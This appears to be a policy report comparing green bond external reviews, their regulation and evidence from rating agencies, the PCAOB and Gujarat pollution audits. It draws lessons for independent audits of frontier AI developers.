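Dorfleitner and colleagues found an average greenium of just under 1 basis point in trading between 2011 and 2020. After allowing for differences in issuer, currency and credit rating, they found that bonds with a second-party opinion had a greenium 3.6 basis points larger than bonds without one. Verification was associated with another 2.5 basis points.

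They also compared grades and found that, relative to bonds without an opinion, the greenium was 5.4 basis points larger for bonds that reviewers had called dark green, 3.8 for medium green and 3.3 for bonds whose opinion gave no shade. So most of the benefit to issuers came from having an opinion at all, and only about 2 basis points depended on how favourable it was. The difference between dark and medium green could have been due to chance.

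No reviewer had given any bond in the sample a negative shade, so the study couldn't test how investors react to a bad review. Such a reaction would be the best evidence that they read the opinions. The study also found no reward for certification or for green ratings, but only 17 of the bonds were certified and only ten were rated, all at the top grade.

Simeth (2022) also found that SPOs were the most effective signal in *The value of external reviews in the secondary green bond market*, and that reviews worked as signals for issuers in the financial industry. The second finding makes sense if investors find it hard to see which projects a bank will lend to. But Apergis and colleagues ranked certifiers and auditors above SPOs for European banks, so the ranking is unsettled even within that industry.

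The largest recent estimates come from prices at the time of sale. Fornari, Pianeselli and Zaghini, in *Environmental score and bond pricing*, a January 2026 European Central Bank working paper, compared 2,589 green bonds with ordinary bonds from similar issuers. For issuers without a published environmental score, the greenium was 16 basis points for green bonds in general and 25 for those with a third-party opinion or certificate. The margin of error for the second figure runs from about 11 to 39 basis points, so the true greenium for reviewed bonds may be no larger than for other green bonds.

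A review may also affect the issuer's share price. In *Shades of green*, Distadio and Johl studied 774 green bonds issued by listed non-financial companies between 2013 and 2021. When a company announced a bond with third-party verification, its shares gained about 0.30 percentage points more than expected over three days. The reaction was stronger for first-time issuers. Companies with poor environmental records benefited particularly from formal assurance reports, which follow professional auditing standards.

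For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.30% gain is $30 million, far more than it could save in interest on a typical bond. Shareholders must have been reacting to something else. Perhaps they believed the company was better managed or had good projects to invest in. They learned about the bond and the review at about the same time, and companies choose whether to buy a review, so the whole $30 million can't be attributed to the review.

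### Near-identical bonds at identical prices

Larcker and Watts had a better natural comparison than most researchers because American cities, states and public universities often sell green and ordinary bonds on the same day, backed by the same borrower. In 2015, for example, Arizona State University sold $362 million of bonds and labelled one series green so that investors could fund sustainable campus buildings. The same deal included an ordinary bond with a similar maturity.

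The study compared 640 pairs of green and ordinary bonds with the same issuer, sale date, maturity and rating. In about 85% of the pairs, the two yields were exactly equal. The green bonds yielded 0.45 basis points more on average, and removing a few unusual pairs eliminated that difference. Certification by the Climate Bonds Initiative made no difference either. Underwriting banks charged about 10% more on average to sell the green bonds, so the label slightly raised issuers' costs.

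The small size of these bonds makes the result more convincing. A few committed green investors could have bought a whole issue and pushed up its price, but they evidently didn't have to pay extra. This matches an earlier survey in which investment firms unanimously told California's state treasurer that they wouldn't accept a lower yield for a green bond.

The banks set both prices on the same day as parts of one deal, and may instead have given both bonds the same yield out of habit. In that case, some buyers might have been willing to pay more, but nobody asked them to.

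### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Extra greenium for reviewed bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Dorfleitner and colleagues | 250 green bonds and ordinary bonds from the same issuers | 3.6 basis points for an SPO, none found for certification |
| Fornari and colleagues | 2,589 green bonds and ordinary bonds from similar issuers | About 9 basis points, but very uncertain |
| Larcker and Watts | 640 municipal pairs sold on the same day | None for certification |

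The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Comparing two bonds from the same issuer cancels out investors' views of that issuer. Fornari and colleagues compared bonds from different issuers, so the 16 basis points they found may partly reflect investors' preference for well-run companies that happen to sell green bonds. They cite a same-issuer study of the euro area that found only about 3 basis points. But same-issuer comparisons leave out any benefit a green bond brings by improving the issuer's reputation and lowering the yields on all its debt.

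Statistical method can affect results as much as the sample does. Malcolm Baker and colleagues studied many of the same municipal bonds as Larcker and Watts, but used a regression that pooled bonds from different issuers and dates. They found that certified bonds yielded 26 basis points less than similar ordinary bonds, while Larcker and Watts found no difference. Larcker and Watts's closer comparison is more believable here because it doesn't depend on a formula to adjust for changes in an issuer's finances.

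Investors may also need a reviewer only for some issuers. Ghitti, Gianfrate and colleagues (2023), in *What's in a shade?*, matched 336 corporate green bonds and found a greenium for those with dark or medium green opinions. But for bonds with a credit rating, the opinion seemed to add no information that investors priced.

That result is strange if investors use opinions to learn about a bond's environmental effects, since credit ratings mainly concern repayment. Companies with ratings are probably larger and better known, so investors may already have formed a view of them. Or investors may treat an SPO partly as a general sign that an obscure issuer is competent. In Dorfleitner and colleagues' sample, 38% of the bonds had no credit rating, and those bonds might account for much of the reward they found.

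### A greenium that came and went

Whether green bonds yielded less than ordinary bonds also depended on the year. Wollny, Derwall and colleagues (2025), in *The Reversal of the Green Bond Premium*, matched 1,349 corporate green bonds with ordinary bonds from the same issuers. On average, the green bonds yielded 6.4 basis points less in 2020 but 6.4 basis points more by 2024. On a new $500 million green bond, an issuer would save $320,000 a year at the 2020 difference and pay an extra $320,000 a year at the 2024 difference.

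Little changed for most bonds, despite the reversal in the average. Before any adjustment for ease of trading, the median difference was close to zero in every year, even in 2024, so a minority of bonds with large differences must have driven the reversal. Wollny and colleagues found the same pattern among the 122 bonds with data for all five years, so new issuers joining the market are not the only cause. Still, it is safer to conclude that the greenium has largely gone than that investors now dislike green bonds. Bauckloh and Kirsch likewise found that the greenium fluctuated around zero in later years.

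Pietsch and Salakhova (2026), in *Can retail investors influence the greenium?*, trace the rise and fall of the greenium in Europe to private individuals. The greenium appeared suddenly in mid-2020, as individuals' share of the green bonds in the study rose from under 5% to over 35%. By late 2023 the greenium was no longer statistically significant. Only the bonds held mainly by individuals showed this pattern. Pietsch and Salakhova suggest that rising interest rates and a weaker economy left these buyers with less money for green bonds.

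The greenium still exists in finance, property and utilities, according to Institut Louis Bachelier's *The greenium still here or already gone*, and is strongest for bonds that meet strict standards such as the European Union's green bond label. The label's compulsory outside review may partly explain this, but so may its tougher rules on what the money can fund. Bonds with the label are also new, and ABN AMRO's *EuGBs outperform regular green bonds* warns that its favourable results rest on a small sample.

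### From a higher price to a greener bond

If investors pay more for reviewed bonds, that doesn't show the bonds are greener. In Dorfleitner and colleagues' model, the greenium equals α × p × G, where G is how green the bond would be if its claims were true, p is the probability investors assign to those claims being true, and α is how much yield they will give up for greenness. Researchers observe only the product, so they can't tell from a larger greenium which of the three factors is higher.

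The 3.6 basis points for an SPO can come from informative reviews, deep suspicion of issuers without one, or investors who would give up a lot for a green bond. If investors would give up 5 basis points for a bond they knew to be green, an opinion that raised their confidence from 20% to 92% would be worth 72% of 5, or 3.6. But in the earlier example of sound and unsound issuers, investors were 70% confident before the review. Raising their confidence to 92% would then be worth only about 1 basis point. It would be worth 3.6 only if they would give up about 16 for a bond they knew to be green.

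A rule that a fund may buy only bonds with a second-party opinion (SPO) can also raise the price of those bonds by increasing demand, even if nobody at the fund reads the opinions. Daniel Cash described fund managers who want the opinion mainly as proof of diligence. A lenient opinion protects such a manager as well as a strict one does, as long as the reviewer has a good reputation.

The evidence on what buyers look for isn't encouraging. Wollny and colleagues cite two studies that found the greenium was no larger for bonds that funded new projects than for bonds that refinanced old ones. Pietsch and Salakhova say that individuals' choices depend little on a bond's real environmental effect. But Wollny and colleagues also report a smaller greenium for companies whose emissions intensity didn't fall after the sale, whom Leung and colleagues called greenwashers. Some investors may therefore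 have recognized these companies in advance.

Flammer found that companies with certified bonds cut their emissions, but Dorfleitner and colleagues found that investors paid more for bonds with second-party opinions (SPOs) and not for bonds with certificates. This mismatch could be an accident, since the samples differ and few bonds had certificates. But an issuer who chose a review based on these prices would have bought an SPO, which has less evidence linking it to emissions cuts.

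Before the 2008 crisis, investors paid extra for a second AAA credit rating but suffered more defaults, even though their own money was at risk. Green bond investors don't lose money when a project does little for the climate, so they have even less reason to check.

A falling greenium is equally poor evidence that reviews have become worse. If individuals stop buying green bonds because their mortgages cost more, the greenium shrinks without any change in the bonds or the reviewers.

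### Who might pay for an AI attestation

A credible attestation could be worth money to an AI developer, even though the developer has no greenium to earn. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the audit think tank AVERI, expects several groups to press developers for audits. Large companies might demand an audit before buying a model. Insurers might require one before covering the developer or a business that depends on AI. Investors might want to know about hidden risks, and could sue if a developer had skipped audits and its share price then collapsed.

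All of these were only possibilities when Brundage described them in January 2026, and no study has yet measured a higher price, a lower insurance premium or a cheaper loan for a developer with an attestation. Insurers seem the most interested. Brundage said he was having many conversations with them, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes its own standards, donated to AVERI, a think tank, because it saw auditing as a way to check compliance. The donation doesn't show that insurers will offer audited developers a discount.

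Shareholders have had more chance to respond since Anthropic went public in November 2026. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If an attestation raised its shares by 0.30%, the gain seen for companies with verified green bonds, that would be worth about $5 billion, thousands of times the cost of a $1 million audit. But the shares rose 17% on the first day, so researchers would struggle to detect a 0.30% change. They would also have only a few listed developers to compare, whereas Distadio and Johl had hundreds of bonds. The clearest reaction so far, the jump in Accenture's shares, benefited an assessor rather than a developer.

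Public buyers could have more influence than their spending alone would give them, because other buyers could copy their requirements. A government department could buy AI only from developers with an attestation, and publish exactly what the assessor must examine. The Swedish pension funds did something similar for green bonds when they asked for an outside opinion before investing. But if any favourable opinion met the requirement, the result would be demand for favourable opinions, as happens among bond funds.

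### When other people bear the harm

Each of these buyers would pay mainly to avoid its own losses. A bank that uses an AI model to answer customers wants to know whether the model gives wrong answers or leaks data. The bank has much less reason to pay for evidence that the same model can't help a stranger make a biological weapon. An insurer cares about the claims it would pay, and harm to people outside its policies costs it nothing unless the law makes developers insure against that harm.

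Shareholders also can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. Even if courts took everything the company owned, its shareholders' expected loss would be only $100 million a year, or 1% of the harm. They would gain from paying up to $100 million a year to remove the danger. A safeguard that cost $500 million a year would lose them money, even though it would prevent $10 billion a year in expected harm.

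Some customers and shareholders would pay for safety out of concern for others, just as some investors accept a lower yield to help the climate. The greenium, the size of that yield difference, suggests how much this might be worth. At its largest it was usually a few hundredths of a percentage point, and much of it disappeared within about three years. A developer would need a stronger reason to delay a profitable model.

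Investors may reward findings that worry the public. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is a reason for concern if safety work can't keep up, but shareholders may see it as good news about next year's products. An accurate assessment could therefore raise a developer's share price because the assessor found something alarming.

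## Who supervises the reviewers

Investors who seldom check what a green bond paid for are even less likely to check the reviewer. A trade body, a non-profit or a government could check reviewers for them. Current arrangements differ mainly in what a careless reviewer stands to lose.

A code of conduct is the weakest form of supervision because it relies on reviewers to follow it voluntarily. Under private accreditation, an organisation chooses who may work under its label and can remove anyone who does poor work. Public registration makes it unlawful to do the work without a public authority's permission. The authority may also have the power to inspect reviewers' files and fine reviewers for breaches it finds there.

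Inspection is most useful where bad opinions rarely come to light on their own. Under Bolton and colleagues' test, future profit must be worth more than fifty times today's gain if only one lenient opinion in fifty is exposed. If inspectors examined a quarter of all opinions and recognised every lenient one, future profit worth about four times today's gain would be enough.

### A code and a private list

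ICMA's guidelines for external reviewers are a code of conduct. ICMA takes reviewers' word that they follow the code, and a reviewer that ignores it breaks no law. Rose reports that when the British government sold green bonds in 2021, it warned investors that the providers of opinions "are not subject to any specific regulatory or other regime or oversight".

The Climate Bonds Initiative runs a form of private accreditation. An issuer that wants its certificate has to hire an approved verifier, so a verifier that lost its approval would lose that work. The verifier could still sell second-party opinions (SPOs) to other issuers, because the Initiative has no legal authority over reviewers.

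The Initiative can also embarrass issuers. In 2022 it told Visa, Con Edison, Boston Properties and several foreign issuers that they had failed to meet its standards on transparency and environmental impact. It had never identified such issuers before in its thirteen-year history. Rose thinks this could discipline reviewers too, but only if the Initiative does some of its own checking. If it relies on the verifiers' reports, it will miss whatever they missed.

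### How a bond earns the European label

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the European Green Bond Regulation, has applied since 21 December 2024. An issuer may ignore it and sell a green bond under ICMA's Principles, but an issuer that calls its bond a "European Green Bond", or "EuGB", must follow its rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) describes the label as a new "gold standard" meant to raise ambition in the whole market.

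The strictest rule is that at least 85% of a bond's proceeds must go to activities that meet the detailed technical criteria in the Taxonomy, the EU's official list of green activities. The other 15% may go to activities for which the EU hasn't yet written criteria, or to certain kinds of international aid, but must still meet the Taxonomy's other requirements. Issuers haven't needed this flexibility so far. *Green Shoots?* (2025), a survey of the first 11 offerings by the law firm Debevoise, found that all of them were fully aligned with the Taxonomy when issued.

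Before the sale, the issuer must fill in a standard factsheet, get a positive opinion on it from an external reviewer, and publish both. After the sale, it reports every year on where the money has gone. Once it has allocated all the money, it must hire a reviewer again to check the final report. An issuer that funds a changing portfolio of assets needs a check for every year the portfolio changes.

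An issuer may also spend the money on a plant that doesn't meet the criteria yet, if it publishes a plan with a deadline before the bond matures. The issuer must then obtain a reviewer's assessment within 60 days of the deadline. Banks may pass the money through a chain of loans or other financial assets, but the chain must be short enough for a reviewer to follow to the end.

These rules require much of what ICMA only recommends. Hunt found that about a third of American green bonds lacked a spending report attested by a third party, whereas every European Green Bond must have one by the end of its life. Still, the reviewer judges the allocation "on the basis of the information provided" to it, so it may not catch an issuer that lies convincingly.

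The label also requires little review of the rest of the company. An issuer must publish at least one report on environmental impact, but having it reviewed is optional. The reviewer has to assess whether the bond fits the issuer's broader environmental strategy only if the issuer chooses that review. A steelmaker with one clean project and several coal-based furnaces could apparently get the label without any reviewer having to assess the furnaces.

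National authorities supervise most issuers. If they suspect a breach, they can suspend an offer for up to ten working days at a time, or prohibit it. Investors have gained less power to enforce an issuer's green promises. Debevoise found that none of the first 11 offerings included covenants or penalties tied to compliance with the Regulation, so those promises still go beyond what issuers are contractually bound to do.

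### What the rules demand of a reviewer

Many of the conflict rules address financial pressure on reviewers. A reviewer's fee can't depend on its verdict, and the analysts who write the review can't take part in negotiating the fee. Before signing a contract, the reviewer must assess and document any conflicts of interest, including those of shareholders who own 10% or more. If it finds an actual conflict that it can't eliminate or manage, it must not issue the review.

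Each review must also disclose any other services the reviewer has provided to the issuer. This clearly improves on the general warning in MSCI's brochure, but the rule doesn't expressly require the reviewer to disclose how much the issuer spends. Because the rule covers services the reviewer itself provides, it may also leave out a credit rating sold by a sister company.

A reviewer that discovers a material error must tell the issuer and the regulator immediately, publish the error, and give reasons for any correction. Vigeo Eiris's unticked coal box concerned a sustainability-linked bond, which the European Green Bond label doesn't cover, but a reviewer that found a similar mistake in its review of a European Green Bond would now have to explain it publicly.

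The rules are weaker against opinion shopping. Reviewers must publish the reviews they issue and explain on their websites any decision to stop providing one. But neither duty clearly covers an issuer that learns informally that a review will be unfavourable and drops it. According to ISS-Corporate, several factsheets that it reviewed in 2025 stayed confidential for months while its clients decided whether to use the label. Those clients may not have been hiding anything, but this confidentiality means that the public can't count the reviews that were abandoned.

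The regulator is better placed to check reviewers' work, because reviewers must keep their working papers, emails with issuers and conflict assessments until five years after the bond matures, and hand them over on request. Griffin and Tang needed internal data of this kind to show that a rating agency had departed from its own model. The retention period is awkward to apply to a bond that the issuer abandons, because that bond never matures.

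The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, supervises the reviewers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/544* (2026) lists what ESMA should look for. A reviewer must record breaches, complaints and near misses, and name someone responsible for fixing each deficiency. Its compliance staff must be able to see whistleblowers' reports and information about the firm's other business lines. The information behind a review must be complete and up to date, and come from credible sources with supporting documents.

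Nearly all of this concerns how a reviewer works. A reviewer with excellent records and a well-staffed compliance department could still decide every doubtful case in the issuer's favor. The Taxonomy limits that leniency because its criteria are detailed and often numerical, so two reviewers who apply the same threshold to the same building have little room to disagree. ICMA's broad categories leave much more room.

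ESMA can withdraw a reviewer's registration, impose fines, and charge periodic penalty payments that build up until the reviewer complies. ESMA has had full supervision of reviewers only since June 2026, so there is hardly any record yet of how it will use these powers.

### Seven entries on a register

Since 21 June 2026, a firm must be registered with ESMA to review European Green Bonds. During a transitional period before that, firms could review them without registering if they notified ESMA. ESMA (2026) published the new register on 22 June and told firms that were only on the transitional list to stop reviewing these bonds.

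ESMA's *External Reviewers of European Green Bonds* lists five entries on the register's first day: Moody's France, Moody's Deutschland, Sustainable Fitch Ireland, S&P Global Ratings Europe and ISS-Corporate. Four belonged to the three big credit rating groups. FSG Sustainable, an Austrian firm, joined in August, and KPMG's French firm joined on 16 October, bringing the register to seven entries from six groups.

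Rose predicted something like this in 2022, when the rules were still a draft. He warned that registration could become a "regulatory license", meaning issuers would buy reviews because the law required them, whether or not investors learned anything from them. Reviewers would then compete on low prices and easy approval. Established firms would benefit because they could best afford the paperwork. He cited a 2015 European Court of Auditors report that found the EU's rules for credit rating agencies had created a two-tier market in which small agencies couldn't compete on equal terms.

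The register is consistent with his prediction but doesn't prove it. Rating groups were already among the largest reviewers before registration began, and they had dealt with ESMA for years as rating agencies. ISS-Corporate, which isn't part of a rating group, advertises that it leads the market for reviews under the label. The two later arrivals aren't rating agencies either.

The small number of European Green Bonds may explain the short list better than the rules do. AFME's *Sustainable Finance Report* (2026), from a trade body for banks and other financial firms, counts 26 of them in 2025, worth €19.2 billion, or 7.8% of the green bonds issued in the EU. If a review before the sale cost $50,000, all 26 would have earned reviewers only about $1.3 million in total. Registration costs €40,000 before any spending on compliance staff. To recover that fee, a firm that reviewed two bonds would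 need €20,000 from each, compared with €1,000 if it reviewed 40.

The label's share of EU green bond issuance is growing, though, and rose to 12% in the first quarter of 2026, according to AFME. *ESG Finance Report Q2 2026* (Suarez, 2026) counted 29 European Green Bonds in the first half of that year, more than in the whole of 2025. *The EU Green Bond Standard after its first year* (Foroni, 2026) found that energy and network utilities had made 16 of the first 35 issues and banks nine. Utilities probably find the Taxonomy easier to use than most issuers do, because wind farms and power grids fit its categories neatly. IEEFA's *First year of European Green Bond Standard sets stage for growth* (2026) notes that the label still covers only a small fraction of the investment that companies report as aligned with the Taxonomy.

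Most green bonds sold in the EU therefore still have reviewers whom ESMA doesn't supervise for that work. Even under the label, the issuer picks a reviewer from the register and pays it.

### Why Sustainalytics is missing

Sustainalytics had been the leading reviewer as recently as two years before it announced its exit, according to Environmental Finance (2026). Its parent company, Morningstar (2024), put Sustainalytics' share of new and updated assessments at 22.7% in the first half of 2024. Anyone who looked only at the register might suspect that ESMA had rejected Sustainalytics, or that it had left to avoid supervision.

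A simpler explanation is that Sustainalytics had no reason to register, because it closed its SPO business in the first quarter of 2026, before registration became compulsory. It didn't say why it closed the business. It hasn't avoided ESMA altogether, because Morningstar Sustainalytics (2026) has told the regulator that it intends to seek authorisation for its ESG ratings, which came under a separate EU law in July 2026.

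Money may have had more to do with it. Morningstar (2026) told shareholders that retiring the product had reduced Sustainalytics' revenue by $1.7 million in the second quarter. At $50,000 each, that is 34 opinions in three months, a small business for a large financial data company. The cost of registering could have contributed to the decision, but nobody has shown that it did. A senior banker quoted by Environmental Finance instead attributed it to SPOs becoming "less decisive" in identifying which bonds have an impact. If investors no longer cared much about the opinions, both a reviewer's reputation and the business of selling opinions would be worth less.

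### Punishing reviewers for one kind of mistake

Rose would rather let investors sue reviewers than have an agency register them. Under American securities law, an expert named in a bond's registration statement can be liable for a false or misleading opinion in it, unless the expert shows that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the opinion. Rose wants this liability to apply to second-party opinions. Lawyers already recognize the risk, and one firm has advised issuers to leave the reviewer's name out of registered offerings.

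Rose's own account of credit ratings contains a strong argument against him. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue rating agencies. An agency could expect legal trouble over a rating that was too high but not over one that was too low. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, whom Rose cites, found that agencies responded by giving lower ratings that were no more accurate. The odds that a poorly rated bond would not default within a year rose to 1.84 times their previous level. Investors also paid less attention to downgrades, after which bond prices fell by an average of 0.65%, compared with 1.02% before the Act.

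Rating agencies also avoided liability as experts after Congress removed their exemption from it. They refused to let issuers include ratings in registration statements. Because regulations required those ratings, some bond sales stopped until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, let issuers leave them out.

Rose partly answers the first problem with the defence for reviewers who investigated properly. He also expects reviewers to pass the cost of lawsuits on to issuers through their contracts, which would give issuers a reason to choose careful reviewers but would also protect careless ones. An AI assessor that could be sued only for missing a danger would have the same motive for excessive caution as a rating agency, and might hedge its findings so heavily that nobody could use them. If a law required an assessment before each release, the few qualified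 assessors could stop releases by refusing to work, much as the rating agencies did.

### Rules for AI assessors

Governments have begun to include audits in AI policy, usually by telling developers to get one. This gives auditors customers, but it improves the audits only if someone also decides who may do them, what counts as a pass, and what happens to an auditor who gets one badly wrong.

The nearest deadline is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. That order suits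 the companies, because each can agree on the scope of the work with its auditor before the standards are set. A voluntary pledge also gives no agency the legal power to discipline an auditor.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The delay leaves time to settle who counts as independent and what the auditor must examine. Unless both are settled well, developers could meet the requirement by hiring the least demanding auditor.

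The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for evaluators and can't find any. The developer picks the evaluator, using the Code's description of a qualified one. If something goes wrong, the European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no body registers the evaluators as ESMA registers reviewers of the EU's green bonds, so the EU supervises the evaluators less closely.

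American legislators have mostly turned to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or approve to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have protected a developer from some lawsuits if it met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

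The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill grew out of a draft published in June. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that under that draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would license the IVOs. If an IVO found that a system was out of compliance or posed an imminent threat, it would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court for a penalty or an order to stop. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, so it is not a neutral source on their merits, but its comparison of the proposals is useful.

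| Arrangement | Who decides which assessors qualify | Standard | Who could act, and against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Green Bond label | ESMA | EU Taxonomy | ESMA against reviewers, national authorities against issuers |
| White House Accord | The developer | Minimum standards for internal controls, due January 2027 | Nobody, since the pledge is voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, using the Code's criteria | The Code and the developer's own framework | European Commission against developers |
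| Connecticut pilot | State consumer protection department | Safety outcomes set by the state | The department, by deciding which IVOs to approve |
| June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Safety outcomes set by the Center | Attorneys general against developers, and the Center through IVOs' licences |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | State attorney general | Set by the accredited private organisation | The attorney general, through accreditation |

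SB 813 had the weakest design of the three IVO schemes because the organisation that certified developers would also have written the standard. If several such organisations competed, each could attract developers by setting a weaker standard. The legal protection would also have given developers a reason to want a certificate even if it was uninformative, as Rose feared would happen with registered bond reviews. Connecticut limits both problems by setting the outcomes itself and offering a smaller legal benefit.

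Fathom also compares the June draft with a proposal by OpenAI. In OpenAI's version, the developer would hire its own auditor, which would not need a government licence, and the Center would set only the audit method. A rule about method might require an auditor to spend 200 hours testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but two developers could both satisfy it with very different levels of risk. Under a rule about outcomes, the model would fail if it gave a novice more than a stated amount of help. Outcome rules are much harder to write because there is no agreed unit for such help. A badly chosen threshold might also be worse than a good method with a published result.

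Under most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its assessor, as bond issuers choose and pay their reviewers. AI Frontiers calls this the main design flaw of IVOs. Even Fathom concedes that a competitive market of IVOs suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks for catastrophic risks.

### An inspector for the auditors

Even after reviewers are licensed, someone has to check their work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that would set standards for AI audits, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

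Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, the profession had largely policed itself. The board's inspectors visit the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. They read the files from some audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory levy on the companies whose accounts are audited.

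The best evidence that inspection helps comes from Lamoreaux (2016), *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, which compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail, and to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls, than auditors in countries that refused to let the inspectors in. The possibility of an inspection seems to have mattered, since a firm couldn't know which of its files the inspectors would open.

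Inspection also drove firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. The firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed, and their clients' next auditors were more willing to give a warning. Rose might count the exits as proof that regulation favours incumbents, but a short register can reflect higher standards as well as barriers to entry. We would need to know what kind of reviewer is missing from ESMA's list to tell which explains its length.

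The PCAOB hasn't made audits reliable. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures exaggerate the problem because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, but they are high after two decades of inspections. KPMG's American firm also hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, then revised its files on those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating in training exams.

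An AI inspectorate would be more exposed to this danger, because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and developers, auditors and the inspectorate would all compete to hire them. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want for auditors should cover inspectors too. The inspectorate would also have to keep a small group of people who know one another well from learning which audits it had chosen to inspect.

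A supervisor would need the legal right to see everything the auditor saw. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, rests on evidence that outsiders can't read, and a supervisor could check whether the conclusions followed from it. The supervisor would also need access to the model. A bond reviewer's file contains most of what the reviewer relied on, but an AI auditor's conclusions depend on how a particular version of the model behaved, and the developer may have replaced that version by the time of the inspection. The rules would have to require developers to keep a working copy of each audited model, with its settings and safeguards, just as the EU requires bond reviewers to keep their records.

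What the inspector publishes also matters. The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, which examines American rating agencies, has found errors that affected ratings, but it withholds the names of the agencies that made them, so investors don't know which ones to avoid. Rose cites this secrecy as one reason the Dodd-Frank reforms achieved little. The PCAOB does name firms when it reports deficient audits, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

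Congress would have to create an inspectorate with these powers, which could take years. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public analyses of how good the existing audits are. This could start sooner, though the analysts couldn't demand confidential files or punish anybody. They could read every published assessment, compare what each assessor tested with what it concluded, and name the assessors whose conclusions went further than their evidence.

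## Who could choose and pay the assessor instead

An inspectorate can punish careless assessors, but a developer that hires its own assessor can still favour lenient ones. The developer usually selects the assessor, pays it, and can end the engagement. A law or contract can assign these powers to different parties. Changing only who pays may achieve little, because an assessor that takes no fee, such as METR, still needs the developer's permission to work. The best evidence on taking all three powers away from the client comes from factories in western India.

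### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The written rules looked strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

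Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At prices that low, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random and put them under new rules for two years.

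Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors, judged by the rechecks, got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the last quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

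The researchers also rechecked some plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings there as within the legal limits, but only 56% of the rechecked readings were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5.

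Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. So the overall result can't be due only to more honest firms volunteering for the new system, though that might explain part of it.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than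 one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

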